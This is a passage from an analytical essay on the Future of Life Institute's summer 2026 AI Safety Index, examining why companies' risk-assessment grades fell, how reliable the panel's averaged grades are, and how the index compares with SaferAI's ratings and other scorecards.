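| Z.ai | D+ (1.50) | F (below 0.7) |
| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) |
| xAI | D (1.18) | D- (0.7 to 1.0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.00) | F (below 0.7) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | F (below 0.7) |

The domain kept the same six indicators, but nearly every company's score fell. Only Meta clearly improved, after it published its long report on Muse Spark. Google DeepMind's score may have barely changed.

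Stricter grading is a more likely explanation for the lower grades than six companies all getting worse at risk assessment in seven months. The clearest evidence comes from Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Both fell from a D to an F, although in both winter and summer the institute found no biology, cyber or AI-research tests from either company and neither answered its survey. Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left the panel, and one new reviewer had joined. The models were more capable too, so reviewers could reasonably expect more testing than they had for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

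None of this explains why OpenAI overtook Anthropic. The winter edition had already credited OpenAI with covering a wider set of risks in more detail than its peers, and Anthropic still finished 0.18 ahead. The change may reflect reviewers' view of Anthropic's outside checks. In summer, they complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and the company gave no clear answer to several survey questions about its testers. That complaint overlooks METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it is now partly out of date because METR has had access inside the company since October.

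The overall scores of the top three barely changed because improvements in other domains nearly cancelled out the fall in risk assessment. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01.

No winter 2026 edition seems to exist yet. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects. The grades therefore don't reflect the Hugging Face breach, the incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer, OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical, or any model released since June. Some of these events would probably lower grades, and others might raise them.

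### How reliable are the grades?

The panel is small, and not every reviewer grades every domain. In the winter edition, the institute needed only three reviewers to calculate a domain score. If one of three reviewers changes a grade from B to C, the domain score falls by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06. A change of 0.03 lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C, and Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. Both differences are smaller than the effect of one reviewer changing one grade, so they mean very little.

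The larger gaps are more trustworthy. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 would remain even if several reviewers changed their scores. In risk assessment, the top three companies are more than 0.6 points ahead of Meta, and in the winter edition they led everyone else by more than a point. But the order of the top three in that domain could easily change with a different panel.

Averages also hide disagreement. Two grades of A- and one F average about 2.5, which is a C+, the same letter grade that three C+ grades would produce. Readers can't tell these cases apart because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Most steps between letter grades are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from D- to F is worth 0.7, so a reviewer's choice between those two grades has an unusually large effect on the weakest companies' scores.

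Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- even though the company had dropped its promise to pause, which one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The increase may have been only 0.05, since the winter score was 2.65 and a B- starts at 2.7.

#### Public documents and surveys

The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and on their answers to a survey, which had 35 questions this time. It admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as a company's safety culture.

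Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the summer survey. Not answering hurts a company's score because reviewers have less evidence and because taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Meta, which had not answered in winter, rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in winter but not in summer, and fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies also moved for other reasons, because Meta published far more about its tests and reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much of either move came from the survey.

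A company's honest answers can also count against it. After OpenAI disclosed how late its outside testers had finished testing GPT-5.5, the institute recommended that it assess the risks of internal use earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the question about timing, and neither received that recommendation. In its summary, the institute says OpenAI was the only company to disclose this, although Meta also answered.

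The institute also reminds reviewers that Chinese companies answer to laws and official standards more than to voluntary promises. This caution is reasonable for subjects such as content labelling, where Chinese law is strict. It is a weaker defence of the companies on risk assessment, because the institute found no binding national rules in China on assessing frontier risks.

#### Which model stands for the company?

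In the index, the institute judges each company's testing by one flagship model, and some of these models are newer than others. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, while OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The institute took much of its evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

The choice probably hurt Anthropic most. Reviewers criticised every company for running no uplift trial on its selected flagship. Anthropic did run trials earlier in 2026, but not on Opus 4.7, the model the institute had selected. The criticism is accurate, and Anthropic could have tested Opus 4.7 too, but a reader who sees only the summary might conclude that no company runs uplift trials any more.

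#### The institute's own aims

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own campaigns. In October 2025, it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Whether a company has endorsed the statement is now one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, the statement would make up only a sixtieth of the overall score, but it is still odd for a rater to give companies credit for supporting its own campaign.

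Policy positions probably have more effect. Reviewers praised Anthropic's generally positive attitude to safety legislation and described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile. This may be a fair reason to trust Anthropic more, but a company that opposes a bill can still run excellent tests.

The institute leaves the grading to its panel, which it says it chose for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest. Several panelists have strong views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates regulation. Views like these would tend to lower every company's grade in risk assessment, so a C+ may be too harsh. They cast less doubt on the ranking, because there is no obvious reason why they would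 put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

One reviewer was sceptical about comparing the companies at all, warning of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. An example would be a company advertising that it ranked first when its grade was a C+.

#### Mistral's reply

Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, came last. It told the news agency AFP that the framework isn't suited to its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

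Mistral's objection is fair for some of the indicators. One covers how well a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have the model on their own computers. But the objection doesn't work for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so it has more reason to find out what the model can do before releasing it. NDTV also notes that the three Chinese companies in the index release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

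### Other scorecards

Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticized the companies' 2025 evaluation reports, runs two smaller projects. AI Lab Watch scores companies on how they work to prevent catastrophes, and AI Safety Claims tracks what they say about the safety of their models. AI Safety Claims is more relevant to who evaluates best, because it compares companies' conclusions with their evidence. But according to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated both sites in September 2025, so they don't cover any model from 2026. They are still useful for checking whether a company has fixed a fault he found in 2025.

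Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, so it is a poor guide to the quality of their evaluations. A company could in principle earn credit for openly describing a weak test. The index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions also predate all the models compared here.

| Scorecard | Who scores | What the score covers | Weights |
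|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | A panel of seven | Six areas of safety practice | Six equal domains, with no fixed weights inside them |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI's researchers | Published safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria in four equal parts |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Work to prevent catastrophes | Not compared here |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford researchers | Disclosure about models | Not compared here |

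SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks provide an unusual test of how much a score depends on the scorer. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own Safety Frameworks domain but had its own panel grade the companies. In late 2025, SaferAI's researchers put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind 2.45 (a C+) and Meta 1.62 (a D+).

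The two groups used nearly the same indicators at about the same time, so most of the disagreement must come from weights and judgment. Unlike SaferAI's researchers, the institute's reviewers gave one grade for the whole domain, which leaves more room for a general impression of the company to affect the result. The reviewers may have been influenced by Google DeepMind's record of safety research, which is much longer than Meta's. But an expert may also notice that a framework is weak in practice even though it meets many criteria on paper. Neither method is clearly better, but SaferAI's is easier to check because it gives reasons for each score.

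The scorecards also share evidence. Besides SaferAI's indicators, the institute used SaferAI's evidence about the frameworks in summer 2026, and it got some of its record of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch. Anthropic came first in both SaferAI's 2025 ratings and the index, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would have provided.
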